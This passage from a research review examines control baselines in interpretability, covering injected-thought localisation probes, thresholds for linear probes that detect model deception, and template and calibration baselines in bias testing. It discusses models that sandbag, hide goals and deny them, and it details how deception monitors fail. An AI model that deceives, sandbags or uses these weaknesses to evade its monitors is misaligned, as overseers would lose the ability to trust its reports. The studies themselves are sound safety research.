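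Lederman and Mahowald also found that injection made Qwen claim other strange experiences. At one layer and strength, it said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It also agreed in 16.3% of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers they consider most reliable, Qwen always made such claims less often than it claimed to have injected thoughts itself. That difference is their main evidence that its reports of injection are more than a willingness to agree with odd suggestions. But they acknowledge that at many other layers, Qwen was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

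Fornasiere and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that some models detect more than a general irregularity. They disturbed a single sentence and asked the models whether the cause was dropout or noise. Two of the eight models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3.8-27B, identified both more accurately as the disturbance grew stronger. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", Qwen3-32B correctly identified noise up to 86.7% of the time. None of 50 unrelated pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern, so the answers depended on the labels' meanings. With the labels "dropout" and "noise", however, Qwen3-32B was strongly biased towards "dropout" and identified noise at most 14.5% of the time.

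This result is difficult to explain with the odd-one-out rule, which does not take the kind of disturbance into account. The result may still fail the second condition of Singh and colleagues, who note that a model could recognise the typical signature of an intervention without representing its own states. They suggest looking inside the model for a signal that responds to many kinds of abnormal processing and that later computation uses as information about the processing itself, for instance to make an answer more cautious.

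## Testing neutral text with no injection

A localisation score means little without the clean score, which is the score for the same text with no injection. Rotating the injection through all k sentences fixes the clean score at 1/k, but this does not hold for other measurements. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that the base version of Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injected thought in about 40% of runs with an injection and 42.3% of clean runs, so the 40% rate is not evidence of partial detection.

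Trained probes need a clean baseline, since they can learn any accidental link between the text and the labels. Neutral sentences make such links less likely but don't rule them out.

### How easily a probe finds the altered sentence

Rubin and colleagues gave a linear probe the same task as the model. If a simple classifier can locate an injection from the activations, a model that reports the location may be using an obvious trace, without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The team chose OLMo 3 because its developers publish the weights from every stage of training.

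The researchers drew 40 passages of nine neutral sentences and injected a vector into each sentence in turn, which gave 360 trials per setting. They repeated this with three random seeds. Half of the passages received a concept vector and half a random direction. They injected the vector at every word of the chosen sentence but not at its label, such as "SENTENCE 4:". The prompt ended with "Answer: SENTENCE", and they took the highest-scoring digit from 1 to 9 as the model's answer. The probe read the activation at that final position. In each round they trained it on 288 trials and tested it on the other 72, keeping all nine versions of a passage on the same side of the split.

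The neutral sentences also supplied the unit of injection strength, the typical activation length r, which is the median over the words of nine sentences in a clean prompt. Rubin and colleagues calibrated Llama 3.1 8B in a similar way, with 40 neutral sentences. They found that the injection Hahami and colleagues used to reach 88% accuracy was about twice as long as a typical activation.

The main comparison uses the 32-billion-parameter model, with injections of four times the typical length at the first layer and a probe reading layer 24. After 8.4 billion training tokens, very early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. In the released base model, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe could therefore read the location easily long before the model could report it, and the model learned to report it without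 assistant training.

The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because it learned from labelled examples and the model saw none. The result also depends on the setting, which the researchers picked after looking at a wider range of settings. With injections at layer 6, the released model was right only 37.7% of the time, against 83.1% for the probe. The probe's success also does not show that the model bases its answer on the same information.

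The probe reached 37.2% even when the model had its initial random weights. When the researchers shuffled the probe's labels, it scored 11.3%. An untrained network can hardly be introspecting, but its attention still passes some of the added vector to later tokens, and what arrives there depends on which sentence the vector was added to. Rubin and colleagues accept that this doesn't rule out introspection in trained models, but they argue that correct localisation alone is weak evidence that a model could report other aspects of its computation.

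### Above chance with nothing injected

The prompt in these trials includes a warning that sentences may be altered and a question about which one was. Rubin and colleagues ran a separate experiment to test whether the location signal depends on those instructions. The input contained only the nine numbered sentences and then more neutral sentences as filler. They injected random directions at layer 6 and trained probes on the activations at line breaks, from immediately after the list to 256 tokens later. They used the pretrained 32B model and three networks with the same architecture and random weights. Training and test passages came from separate pools of sentences.

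The zero-strength control used the same procedure with α = 0. Each trial still had a recorded target sentence, but the activations were unchanged, so the label was arbitrary. A probe should then be right one time in nine. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent, averaged over three seeds.

| Strength α | Random weights, after the list | Random weights, 256 tokens later | Pretrained, after the list | Pretrained, 256 tokens later |
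|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.5 | 10.9 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| 1 | 12.2 | 11.5 | 24.3 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 16.9 | 13.5 | 50.7 | 14.1 |
| 4 | 27.4 | 19.1 | 53.0 | 14.8 |
| 8 | 31.5 | 21.5 | 48.1 | 14.3 |

In the random networks, control accuracy was near 11.1%, the rate expected from guessing. In the pretrained model, the probes were right on 77 of 540 test trials after the list and on 76 of 540 at the later position. Guessing would get 60 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 7.

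The excess is only three percentage points, but it affects how to interpret the last column. After 256 tokens of filler, accuracy at strength 4 is 14.8%, which shows no sign of a remaining trace of the injection when compared with the measured baseline of 14.1%. Compared with the theoretical baseline of 11.1%, the same accuracy would look like a faint trace. The excess hardly matters immediately after the list, where accuracy rises from 14.3% to about 50%.

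The zero-strength control removes the injection but keeps the labels, so an accidental connection between labels and text would still raise the probe's score. Shuffling the labels, as in the main experiment, could not have revealed this problem because it breaks every connection between labels and activations, including accidental ones.

### Luck or a hidden link

Rubin and colleagues tested whether chance could explain the elevated scores. They kept the probes' predictions on the clean trials fixed, shuffled the correct labels among the trials within each seed, and counted how many predictions matched. Of 50,000 shuffles, the share that matched at least as many predictions as the real labels did was 0.014 for the position after the list and 0.018 for the later position. For the random networks, the shares were 0.411 and 0.580, which is consistent with chance.

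This first test keeps the trained probe fixed. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels 199 times, refitted the probes each time, and compared the results with those from probes refitted on the original labels. After correction for testing two positions, the p-values were 0.010 and 0.035. The first is about the lowest possible with 199 shuffles.

Both tests are evidence that the high scores were not due to chance, but weaker evidence than four small p-values might suggest. The two positions come from the same trials, so they aren't independent replications. The researchers also ran the tests after noticing the high scores, and they did not correct for the many other cells that could have looked odd, even though a large enough table will usually contain a surprising cell by chance.

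They also looked for a flaw in the procedure and found none. They had balanced the target positions and shuffled them before drawing the sentences, the probe's input included neither the label nor its distance from the line break, and their code did not change the activations at zero strength. They therefore call the elevation unexplained.

The normal scores in the random networks do not rule out a flaw in the procedure, because a hidden link between labels and text might be readable only in the pretrained model. Suppose a quirk of the sampling gave passages with target 3 slightly more sentences about animals. A linear probe could easily detect this in a pretrained model's representations, but probably not in a random network's. Both kinds of network used the same three data seeds, so new seeds would be a useful test. An abnormal score caused by luck would disappear, while one caused by a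 flaw in the sampling should return. Testing every passage with all nine targets, as in the main experiment, would also solve the problem, because it fixes the zero-strength score at exactly 11.1%.

Rubin and colleagues retract none of their results, but because of the anomaly they make no claim about how pretraining changes the spread of the signal. At strength 8, the probe reads the location 256 tokens later in 21.5% of trials in random networks and 14.3% in the pretrained model, which could suggest that pretraining taught the network to damp the disturbance or keep it local. Their claim about random networks stands, since the controls there were normal and every location test they had planned in advance for strengths 4 and 8 was significant. A probe that saw only the length of each activation stayed near chance, so the location signal is not just a difference in activation size.

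A model's score with no injection can also differ from the expected value for a harmless reason. In the paired-sentence task of Fornasiere and colleagues, models generally scored 50% when the researchers disturbed neither sentence, but Olmo 3.1 32B scored lower because it answered "neither", which was true but counted as an error. For this model, the researchers then compared only the scores of the two sentence labels.

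### Taking away the numbers

Rubin and colleagues also checked whether their probes depended on the form of the list. They trained probes on the random networks at strength 8, froze them, and tested them on new text immediately after the list. On new numbered sentences, the probes were right 20.6–28.9% of the time. Without the numbering, accuracy on the same sentences fell to 11.1–12.2%, which is chance.

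The researchers warn that deleting "SENTENCE 4:" and the other labels also shortens the input, which moves every sentence to a different token position and closer to the line break where the probe reads. A probe that had learned where each sentence usually falls in the input would fail because of this shift alone, so the result doesn't establish that the probes had learned to use the labels. Replacing all nine numbers with the same digit would remove the numbering without changing the input's length.

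Like a poor score on a new topic, the failure doesn't mean the location was missing from the activations. Training a new probe on unnumbered lists would show whether it was.

This result shows how narrow a fixed pool of control text can be. The test passages contained new sentences, but these were still short neutral statements in the same layout, so the test doesn't measure accuracy on prose, dialogue or even an unnumbered list.

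### Choosing items the model doesn't prefer

The sentences in these experiments count as neutral because of their topic. A study published in September 2026, which traced localisation to particular attention heads (the units that move information between tokens), instead measured how the model responds to each item before using that item. Its task lists ten single words and asks the model which position received an injection, and the model may also answer "none".

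The researchers first showed the models lists with nothing injected and began the answer for them with "It is located in TOKEN", so that they had to choose a position. They tried each word in all ten positions and discarded words that the models strongly tended to choose. From the rest they assembled groups of ten words with similar average chances of being chosen, checking each group in several orders. This produced 30 lists for each stage, and no word appeared in more than one stage.

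One of the resulting lists contains "suppress" and "accuses", and another contains "attributing" and "advocating", so the words are not especially bland. They are neutral only in that the model chooses no word much more often than its neighbours, which is the property that matters for localisation. A plain sentence such as "The dog barks loudly" could draw answers away from an injection as easily as "accuses" if the model happened to favour it. Using a pool of plain sentences offers some protection, but knowing how much requires measuring the model's preferences.

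Screening of this kind compares the positions with each other under a forced choice, but the real task also offers "none". Even with a balanced list, a model may name a position when nothing has been injected. The researchers therefore ran 30 clean prompts for each of six kinds of label: digits, letters and number words, each in order and shuffled. Averaged over the six, Qwen3-4B correctly answered "none" on 89.4% of the clean prompts, Gemma 3 12B on 87.8%, and Llama 3.1 8B on 62.8%. With shuffled digits, Llama was correct on only 4 of the 30 prompts (13.33%).

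The words were the same throughout, so the labels must be responsible for the fall. In this setting, the fact that Llama names a position is almost no evidence of an injection, and only the choice of the right position is informative. The clean runs also show what score to expect from guessing. If the model names a position on a share f of clean prompts, and the researcher scores those answers against each of ten targets in turn, the result is

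f / 10

Llama's guessing rate is 8.7% with shuffled digits and 3.0% with ordered digits, where it named a position on 9 of the 30 clean prompts. An accuracy of 9% would therefore be close to the guessing rate with shuffled digits but three times the guessing rate with ordered digits.

### Concept words and random directions

Two further controls changed one position without injecting a concept into the activations. In the first, the researchers replaced one of the ten words with the concept word, such as "bread", or with a random word from the model's vocabulary.

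In the second control, they injected random directions of the same length as the concept vectors, at the same layers. They drew 600 directions and tried each one at every position of every list, for a total of 180,000 trials per model.

The table shows how often, in per cent, each model named the changed position when the labels were ordered digits. The first row is f/10 from the clean runs. For the last two rows, the researchers ranked concept words by how well the models had located them on other lists, then took the poorly located concepts from the bottom of the final ranking and the well located ones from the top.

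| Change at one position | Qwen3-4B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| Concept word in the text | 1.00 | 9.55 | 3.17 |
| Random word in the text | 0.95 | 9.35 | 2.09 |
| Random direction injected | 0.84 | 6.71 | 0.00 |
| Poorly located concept injected | 1.67 | 20.97 | 18.30 |
| Well located concept injected | 48.28 | 69.34 | 83.67 |

Writing the concept word into the text has a much smaller effect than injecting a well-located concept, so the word's meaning in that position cannot explain the injection results. Across the three models and six kinds of label, the concept word had no consistent advantage over a random word.

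However, the replaced words had some effect, since every figure in those two rows is about three to five times the clean one. A general increase in how often the model names a position probably doesn't explain this for Llama, because it would have had to name one in about 95% of runs, up from 30%. More probably, an unscreened word among screened ones drew a few of the answers.

This control covers only mild oddities. In a list of ten loosely related words, an eleventh word hardly stands out. The typos in the replies to Godet's post and the obsession prompts of Singh and colleagues stand out more. The September researchers say that their test does not measure how well models detect odd meanings in general.

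Injecting random directions did not make the models name positions more often. Llama named one in 24.9% of these runs and 30% of clean ones, and the other two models' rates were also close to or below their clean rates. The researchers conclude that the models respond to the content of the injection, not merely to being disturbed, which is evidence against a general anomaly detector.

The reported figures give some reason for caution. When Llama named a position, it chose the disturbed one 27% of the time (6.71 out of 24.90), and Qwen3-4B did so 25% of the time. An answer unrelated to the disturbance would be right 10% of the time. The random directions seem to have influenced which position these two models named, without making them more likely to name one. Gemma showed no such effect.

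The comparison is also uneven, because the researchers chose the layer and strength that worked best for concept vectors and then kept the concepts that worked best, but did not filter the random directions. The poorly located concepts are a fairer comparison. They still did better than random directions in all three models, so selection cannot explain the whole difference, although these concepts had also passed an early round of screening.

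In other experiments, models located disturbances with no meaning, such as the noise used by Fornasiere and colleagues. Rubin and colleagues' released OLMo model located random directions injected at layer 6 in 32.6% of trials, compared with 42.8% for concept vectors and 11.1% for guessing. Both tasks disturbed whole sentences instead of single words, and neither offered "none" as an answer. Removing only the "none" option from the ten-word task would show whether random directions leave no usable trace there, or leave one that the models tend not to report.

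## Ordinary chat used to set a probe's threshold

A probe used to flag responses gives each one a score, and the researcher must decide what score counts as a detection. Researchers commonly run the probe on ordinary chat and choose a threshold that few of those responses exceed. The share of those responses that exceeds it is the false-positive rate.

### A probe for deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes to detect when Llama 3.3 70B was being deceptive, and used ordinary chat to set the threshold.

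*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* describes a probe trained on pairs with the same factual statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. The researchers supply the statement as the model's answer and leave out the last five tokens. The probe might read "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. Both halves of a pair have the same topic and wording in the statement, so these cannot help the probe. But the instructions differ, and only one mentions deception.

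A second probe learned from role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

The researchers tested their probes on more realistic deception, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a test. The probes' AUROC (the ranking measure called AUC in the topic experiments) was above 0.96. The researchers then set the threshold so that the probes wrongly flagged 1% of responses to Alpaca, the collection of ordinary instructions.

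Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) note in *Did you lie?* that the reported detection rate at this threshold was at least 96%. When they repeated the work, they found a discrepancy in the released code for setting the threshold, and correcting it lowered the rate to 73.2%. AUROC could not have revealed this problem because it depends only on how the probe ranks responses, not on the threshold.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may detect topics related to deception instead of deception itself. The probes also sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

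### What a 1% rate on chat measures

Suppose a researcher scores 1,000 control responses and puts the threshold just below the tenth-highest score. Ten responses, or 1%, raise an alarm. If the responses are independent, the 95% interval for the true alarm rate runs from about 0.5% to 1.8%. With one alarm in 100 responses, the interval would run from about 0.2% to 5.4%.

Very small control sets cannot support a low rate even if they produce no alarms. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a researcher who sees no alarms needs n control examples, where

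(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

A rate of 10% requires at least 29 examples, 5% requires 59 and 1% requires 299. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) applies this requirement to several datasets and finds that one of them has only 23 suitable controls, too few to set a threshold even for the 10% rate.

A small error in the false-positive rate can greatly change how many positive cases a probe catches. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for false claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the positive cases when its threshold was set at 2% false positives on neutral turns, but only 18.9% when it was set at 1%.

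The confidence interval for the false-alarm rate applies only to text like the control text. One experiment in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate, and the control data supported a rate below 8.92% with 95% confidence. On the test data, 14 of 75 negative cases (18.67%) raised an alarm. If the control and test data had come from the same source, a rate this high would have had a probability of about 0.2%.

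*Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of probes for attempts to bypass a model's safety rules, warns that curated sets of instructions can differ substantially from what real users write. Alpaca is a curated set, so a 1% rate on it may not hold in everyday use.

### Honest text about lying

Ordinary chat contains few summaries of fraud trials or explanations of how con artists work. If a probe responds partly to the subject of lying, such texts will score higher than the control set even when the model is honest.

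The following figures are invented. Suppose scores for each kind of text follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average score rises by 2 if the text is about lying and by another 2 if it is actually deceptive.

| Kind of response (invented figures) | Average score | Flagged at threshold 2.33 | Flagged at threshold 4.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0 | 1% | almost 0% |
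| Honest text about lying | 2 | 37% | 1% |
| Deceptive text about lying | 4 | 95% | 37% |

A researcher who sets the threshold on ordinary chat would choose 2.33 and correctly report 95% detection with 1% false positives, but the probe would flag more than a third of honest texts about lying. If 300 of 10,000 honest responses were about lying, they would cause about 110 false alarms, compared with 97 from the other 9,700. Raising the threshold to 4.33 would reduce the false positive rate on honest texts about lying to 1%, but the probe would then miss most of the deception.

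Probes for harmful requests show a similar pattern. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested five of them on 70 pairs, each made up of a harmful request and a closely matched harmless one. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on a broad set of harmful and harmless requests, and they rarely flagged the harmless prompts in a standard test set. On the matched pairs, AUROC fell to between 0.701 and 0.860. At the same threshold, the probes flagged between 48 and 69 of the 70 harmless requests. Choosing a new threshold from matched pairs still left an error rate of 23–33%, so the threshold was only part of the problem.

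### Lies that deceive nobody

*Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) tests the two deception probes on responses that resemble deception but are not meant to fool anyone. In one test, an actor rehearses a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery. In others, the model translates or paraphrases a lie that someone else supplied.

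Both probes flagged 87–100% of the recited lines, with rates in the same range for sarcasm and for a game of giving only wrong answers. They flagged fewer than 36% of the translations and paraphrases. The recitals, translations and paraphrases all reuse lies from the role-play data, so if the subject of lying were enough to trigger the probes, all three should have scored high. The low rates count against a purely topical explanation, although all these figures depend on the threshold chosen.

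Task framing probably matters too. When the model answered as a medieval peasant with mistaken beliefs, the probe trained on role-play flagged 96% of responses, while the one trained on pairs of instructions flagged 4%. The sarcastic and wrong-answer responses also contain false statements, so these tests cannot show whether the probes respond to falsehood or to framing.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* gives an example in which the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. A customer asks whether Boeing knew about a software problem before two crashes, and the model answers truthfully. A probe trained with the original instructions flagged the answer as deceptive, but one trained with instructions about overt lies correctly classified it as honest.

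The same study argues that such probes detect an intention to deceive. Across 2,000 probes, the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of factual statements explained 2.5%. This is good evidence that the topic of the training facts matters little, but the probes could be detecting that the instructions mention deception rather than an intention to deceive.

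Two other studies make this alternative harder to dismiss. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that probes trained on honest and deceptive instructions could still distinguish the instructions when the responses made no relevant claim. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) examined Gemma 3 models instructed to answer falsely, which gave the correct answer anyway in 29–41% of cases. The probes detected these cases as well as successful lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. Kumar notes that the probes could be detecting an intention to deceive or only the kind of prompt.

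Kumar also reports that changes of style, such as writing like a pirate, reduced the probes for the largest model to chance level. After training on four such styles, the probes reached an average AUROC of 0.983 on four others, so narrow training data had caused much of the failure.

### True and false answers to the same question

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, matched the topic much more closely. They asked models factual questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing took place on a film set. The models answered once as a helpful assistant and once as a character with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist.

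In the first test, each answer stayed with the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. In the second, the researchers placed both answers after the character's prompt, so the topic and prompt were the same and only the answer differed. A third test used questions for which the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

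| Training data for the probe | Separate prompts | Same prompt | Correct answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, pairs of instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false answers to the same prompts | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe by von Klinski and colleagues | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe trained on pairs of instructions fell below chance once the prompts were the same. The probe in the third row was trained on answers that shared a prompt, and its score hardly changed. But it failed badly when the correct answer broke an instruction, probably because true answers in its training data usually followed instructions.

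The new probe, also linear, was trained on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. Some of the training prompts told the model to give the wrong answer, which separated truth from obedience. The probe's AUROC was at least 0.900 in both of the first two tests on all three models, which is strong evidence that a linear probe can distinguish true from false answers on the same topic.

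The result is less decisive for deception. A conspiracy theorist who believes the Moon landing was staged is not trying to deceive anyone. Von Klinski and colleagues count a model's answer in that role as a lie because it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, but a probe for deceptive intention could reasonably score it as honest. The scores also measure ranking, so they do not show how many honest answers would exceed a threshold set on Alpaca.

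### Filtering out the telltale text

Removing parts of the text is another way to find out what a probe relies on. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, did this for three behaviours: sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias.

The text often reveals such behaviour. A system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model's reasoning may include a plan to do so. Filtering out these tokens lowered AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting. The researchers also trained models to show the behaviour without mentioning it. AUROC on these models was 0.58 for bias and 0.51 (close to chance) for sandbagging, compared with 0.74 and 0.89 on unfiltered text.

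The drop shows that the probes depended heavily on explicit evidence of sandbagging, such as "I will answer this incorrectly". Filtering out such evidence does not test how a probe scores text that only shares the topic, such as an essay about why students fail exams on purpose. The remaining signal could also come from topic, and the lower scores on the specially trained models could partly reflect other changes from that training.

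*The Illusion of Intent* comes closer to testing shared subject matter. It found that removing highly predictive words reduced the AUROC of probes for malicious intent from 1.0 to below 0.10, which means the probes ranked most pairs of harmless and malicious prompts in the wrong order. It also compared harmless and malicious prompts with the same vocabulary, which exposed further weaknesses.

### The same denial from two models

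The strongest recent evidence for deception probes comes from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which almost entirely removed differences in the text between lies and honest denials. It compared two models, each trained to pursue a hidden goal. Both denied having a particular goal, which was true for one model and a lie for the other. With the models' reasoning removed, a probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. It caught 94% of the lies with 3% false positives.

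Topic cannot explain this result, because the question and denial were the same. The probe was a small transformer trained on 163,016 varied conversations, so the result does not show that a simple linear probe would do as well. Performance varied across eight such models, with AUROC below 0.85 for three. The researchers set the thresholds on the same kind of honest denial as in the test, not on ordinary chat, and warn that false positives may be a problem in practice.

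Cooney and colleagues tested thresholds set on Alpaca, using a similar group of models with hidden traits. One model, for example, secretly assumed that the user was female but denied knowing the user's gender. For honest controls, they used questions in the same format on topics where the model had no hidden assumption, such as the user's age.

They rebuilt the instruction-pair probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and compared it with a new probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?". Both probes had a median AUROC of 0.75, but the rebuilt probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of lies and honest answers classified correctly) of 0.52, and the new one had 0.65. Guessing gives 0.50. If the scores for lies and honest answers were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, so the rebuilt probe's threshold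 seems to have been badly placed for these questions.

One possible reason is that the researchers set the second probe's threshold on Alpaca conversations with the same "did you lie?" question added at the end, so its control text shared an important part of the test format, though the topics were still ordinary. The two probes also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the control text. Setting the first probe's threshold on a separate set of honest answers to the control questions would show how much of the loss came from using ordinary chat.

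## Templates, empty prompts and non-words as text without content

The controls described so far, from "The dog barks loudly" to ordinary chat, all have a topic. Other researchers have tried to remove the topic by using sentences with almost no meaning beyond one inserted word, inputs such as "N/A", and strings of invented words. Most of this work dates from 2019 to 2024 and used models that newer ones have since replaced, but researchers still use the methods. The stock phrase "Tell me about", which Lindsey used to build concept vectors, serves much the same purpose as the sentence templates in early bias tests.

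### Bias tests in bleached sentences

May, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, examined whether models that turn a sentence into a vector reproduce human stereotypes. They extended a test for single words. It compares two sets of target words, such as European American and African American names, with two sets of attribute words, such as pleasant and unpleasant ones. For each target word w, the test computes

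s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where a runs over the pleasant words and b over the unpleasant ones. The effect size is

d = (mean s in first set − mean s in second set) / standard deviation of s over both sets

A d of 0 means that the two sets of targets have the same average association, and d cannot exceed 2.

May and colleagues put each word into templates to make sentences such as "This is Katie", "Jamel is here" and "This is evil". They call the templates "semantically bleached" because the templates are designed to convey little beyond the inserted word. A name occurs in typical contexts in the training data, and they wanted to measure associations with the name, not with those contexts.

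The table gives effect sizes for words alone and for words in templates. The first row uses a plain average of GloVe vectors. Positive values mean that flowers, or European American names, are closer to the pleasant words.

| Model | Flowers and insects, words | Flowers and insects, templates | Names, words | Names, templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged GloVe | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 0.52 |
| GPT | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.19 |
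| BERT | 0.22 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.05 |

Differences within the pairs of columns show that the templates affected the results. A preference for flowers was clear in GPT and BERT only when the words were placed in templates, and the templates more than halved the effect for names in GloVe. Since GloVe's vectors are fixed, this reduction must come from the vectors of the template words.

May and colleagues had doubts about the templates. They expected a test of whether men are associated with mathematics and women with art to agree with the same test using science in place of mathematics. In templates, BERT gave p-values of 0.00001 for mathematics and 0.14 for science, and GPT gave 0.89 and 0.0001. May and colleagues suggest that the templates may be less bleached than they had expected, or that cosine similarity may be a poor measure for these models.

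### How the template changes the measured bias

In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers*, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2022) tested whether the templates are neutral. They measured gender bias in BERT on 20 random subsets of professions, using one template at a time. If the templates are neutral, they should all rank the subsets in roughly the same order, and the scores from any two should correlate strongly.

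Many pairs of templates ranked the subsets of professions differently by bias. "There is the …" and "The … is there" contain the same words, but the correlation between their scores was −0.07. For "The … is a person" and "It is the …", it was −0.48, so subsets that looked more biased in one template tended to look less biased in the other. The choice of professions cannot explain this, because both templates used the same subsets. However, all the subsets came from the same lists, so they may have differed little in bias, which would make their order easy to change.

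These correlations use the activation on a special token at the start of BERT's input, which researchers often take to represent the whole sentence. When Delobelle and colleagues used the activation on the inserted word instead, the templates agreed much better. The subsets therefore did differ measurably, and much of the disagreement came from the template's influence on the sentence vector. The replication of Lindsey's copying experiment in Gemma 3 27B also needed vectors taken from the concept word instead of the end of the prompt.

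A template does harm mainly when it affects some words more than others. An effect shared by every word mostly cancels, because the test compares words within the same templates. Subtracting the average of baseline words doesn't solve the problem, because any effect that "Tell me about" has specifically on "grief" remains.

Delobelle and colleagues also checked how bleached the templates were. They count two templates as equally bleached if BERT gives each word the same probability of filling the gap in both. They measured how far each template was from "This is the …" using relative entropy, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The first column of figures covers only gendered words such as "woman". The second covers BERT's whole vocabulary and comes from an earlier version of the study, Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues (2021).

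| Template | Intended as bleached | Distance, gendered words | Distance, all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| That is the … | Yes | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| There is the … | Yes | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| The … is there. | Yes | 0.14 | 1.15 |
| The … is a person. | Yes | 0.17 | 2.35 |
| The … is a (blank). | Yes | 0.83 | 2.57 |
| The … is an engineer. | No | 1.49 | 4.70 |
| The … is a nurse with superior technical skills. | No | 0.72 | 5.02 |

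Over the whole vocabulary, every bleached template is closer to the reference template, "This is the …", than either of the unbleached ones, so bleaching removes much of the content. But the test is about gender, and for gendered words the template with a blank is further from the reference than the sentence about a nurse. A small distance also doesn't guarantee agreement, since the bias scores of "There is the …" and "The … is there" are unrelated even though both templates are close to the reference.

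In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) edited templates from earlier studies by hand while keeping their meaning. Across four tasks, the edits changed measured bias by anything from an 81% reduction to a 162% increase. Delobelle and colleagues conclude that results from bleached templates are hard to defend until researchers have a validated way of choosing the templates. They recommend also measuring bias in the tasks people use the models for.

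### Correcting for the answer to "N/A"

The bias tests put a word inside nearly empty text. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, instead used such text as the whole input to find out which answer a model tends to give when there is nothing to judge.

They gave GPT-3 a few labelled examples in the prompt, such as film reviews marked "Positive" or "Negative", followed by a new review to classify. Reordering the examples could change the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. The model favoured labels that were frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and labels that are common words in general. These preferences mostly shifted all the predictions in the same direction, which suggested a simple correction:

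1. Keep the prompt and its examples, but replace the new review with "N/A".
2. Record the probability of each label y.
3. For a real review, divide the probability of each label by the one recorded for "N/A", and choose the label with the highest result:

q(y) = p(y | review) / p(y | "N/A")

With one prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. Suppose it then gives a real review 55% (an invented figure).

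| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| "N/A" | 0.618 | 0.382 |
| Review | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Review divided by "N/A" | 0.89 | 1.18 |

The prediction changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the correction amounts to raising the threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 61.8%.

With no examples in the prompt, the correction raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy at sorting news articles by topic from 43.9% to 73.9%. It made little difference where the model already did well. With eight examples, the model's accuracy on film reviews went from 95.6% to 95.3%.

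Zhao and colleagues also compared different empty inputs. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Its last row shows their usual choice, an average over the empty string, "N/A" and the token that BERT-style models use for a blank.

| Input used for the correction | Film reviews | News topics |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 66.5 | 48.5 |
| "the" | 69.1 | 59.0 |
| "abc" | 77.5 | 57.3 |
| "N/A" | 74.2 | 64.5 |
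| "the man." | 79.4 | 62.0 |
| Random letters | 79.3 | 64.5 |
| Average of three inputs | 79.0 | 66.5 |

Every input improved accuracy, so the method does not depend on finding a perfectly neutral one. But results for single inputs differ by up to ten points, and inputs with less content don't reliably do better. For example, "The man." did better than "the" on both tasks, although it has more meaning.

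### Random words from the same domain

*Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (Fei, Hou and colleagues, 2023) argues that an input such as "N/A" misses an important kind of bias. Suppose a model must decide from medical notes whether a patient is sick or healthy. Medical vocabulary occurs more often in text about sick people, so it may bias the model towards "sick" even when the notes describe a healthy patient. "N/A" cannot reveal this bias because it contains no medical vocabulary.

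They demonstrated the effect with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on a dataset of tweets labelled as hateful or neutral. When the input consisted of random English words, the model had no preference between the labels. With random words from the tweets themselves, it gave "hate" a probability of 0.95. The tweets were almost evenly divided between the two labels, so this preference was an error. Fei and colleagues define the domain bias of a task as

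bias = ½ Σ | p(y | random English words) − p(y | random words from the dataset) |

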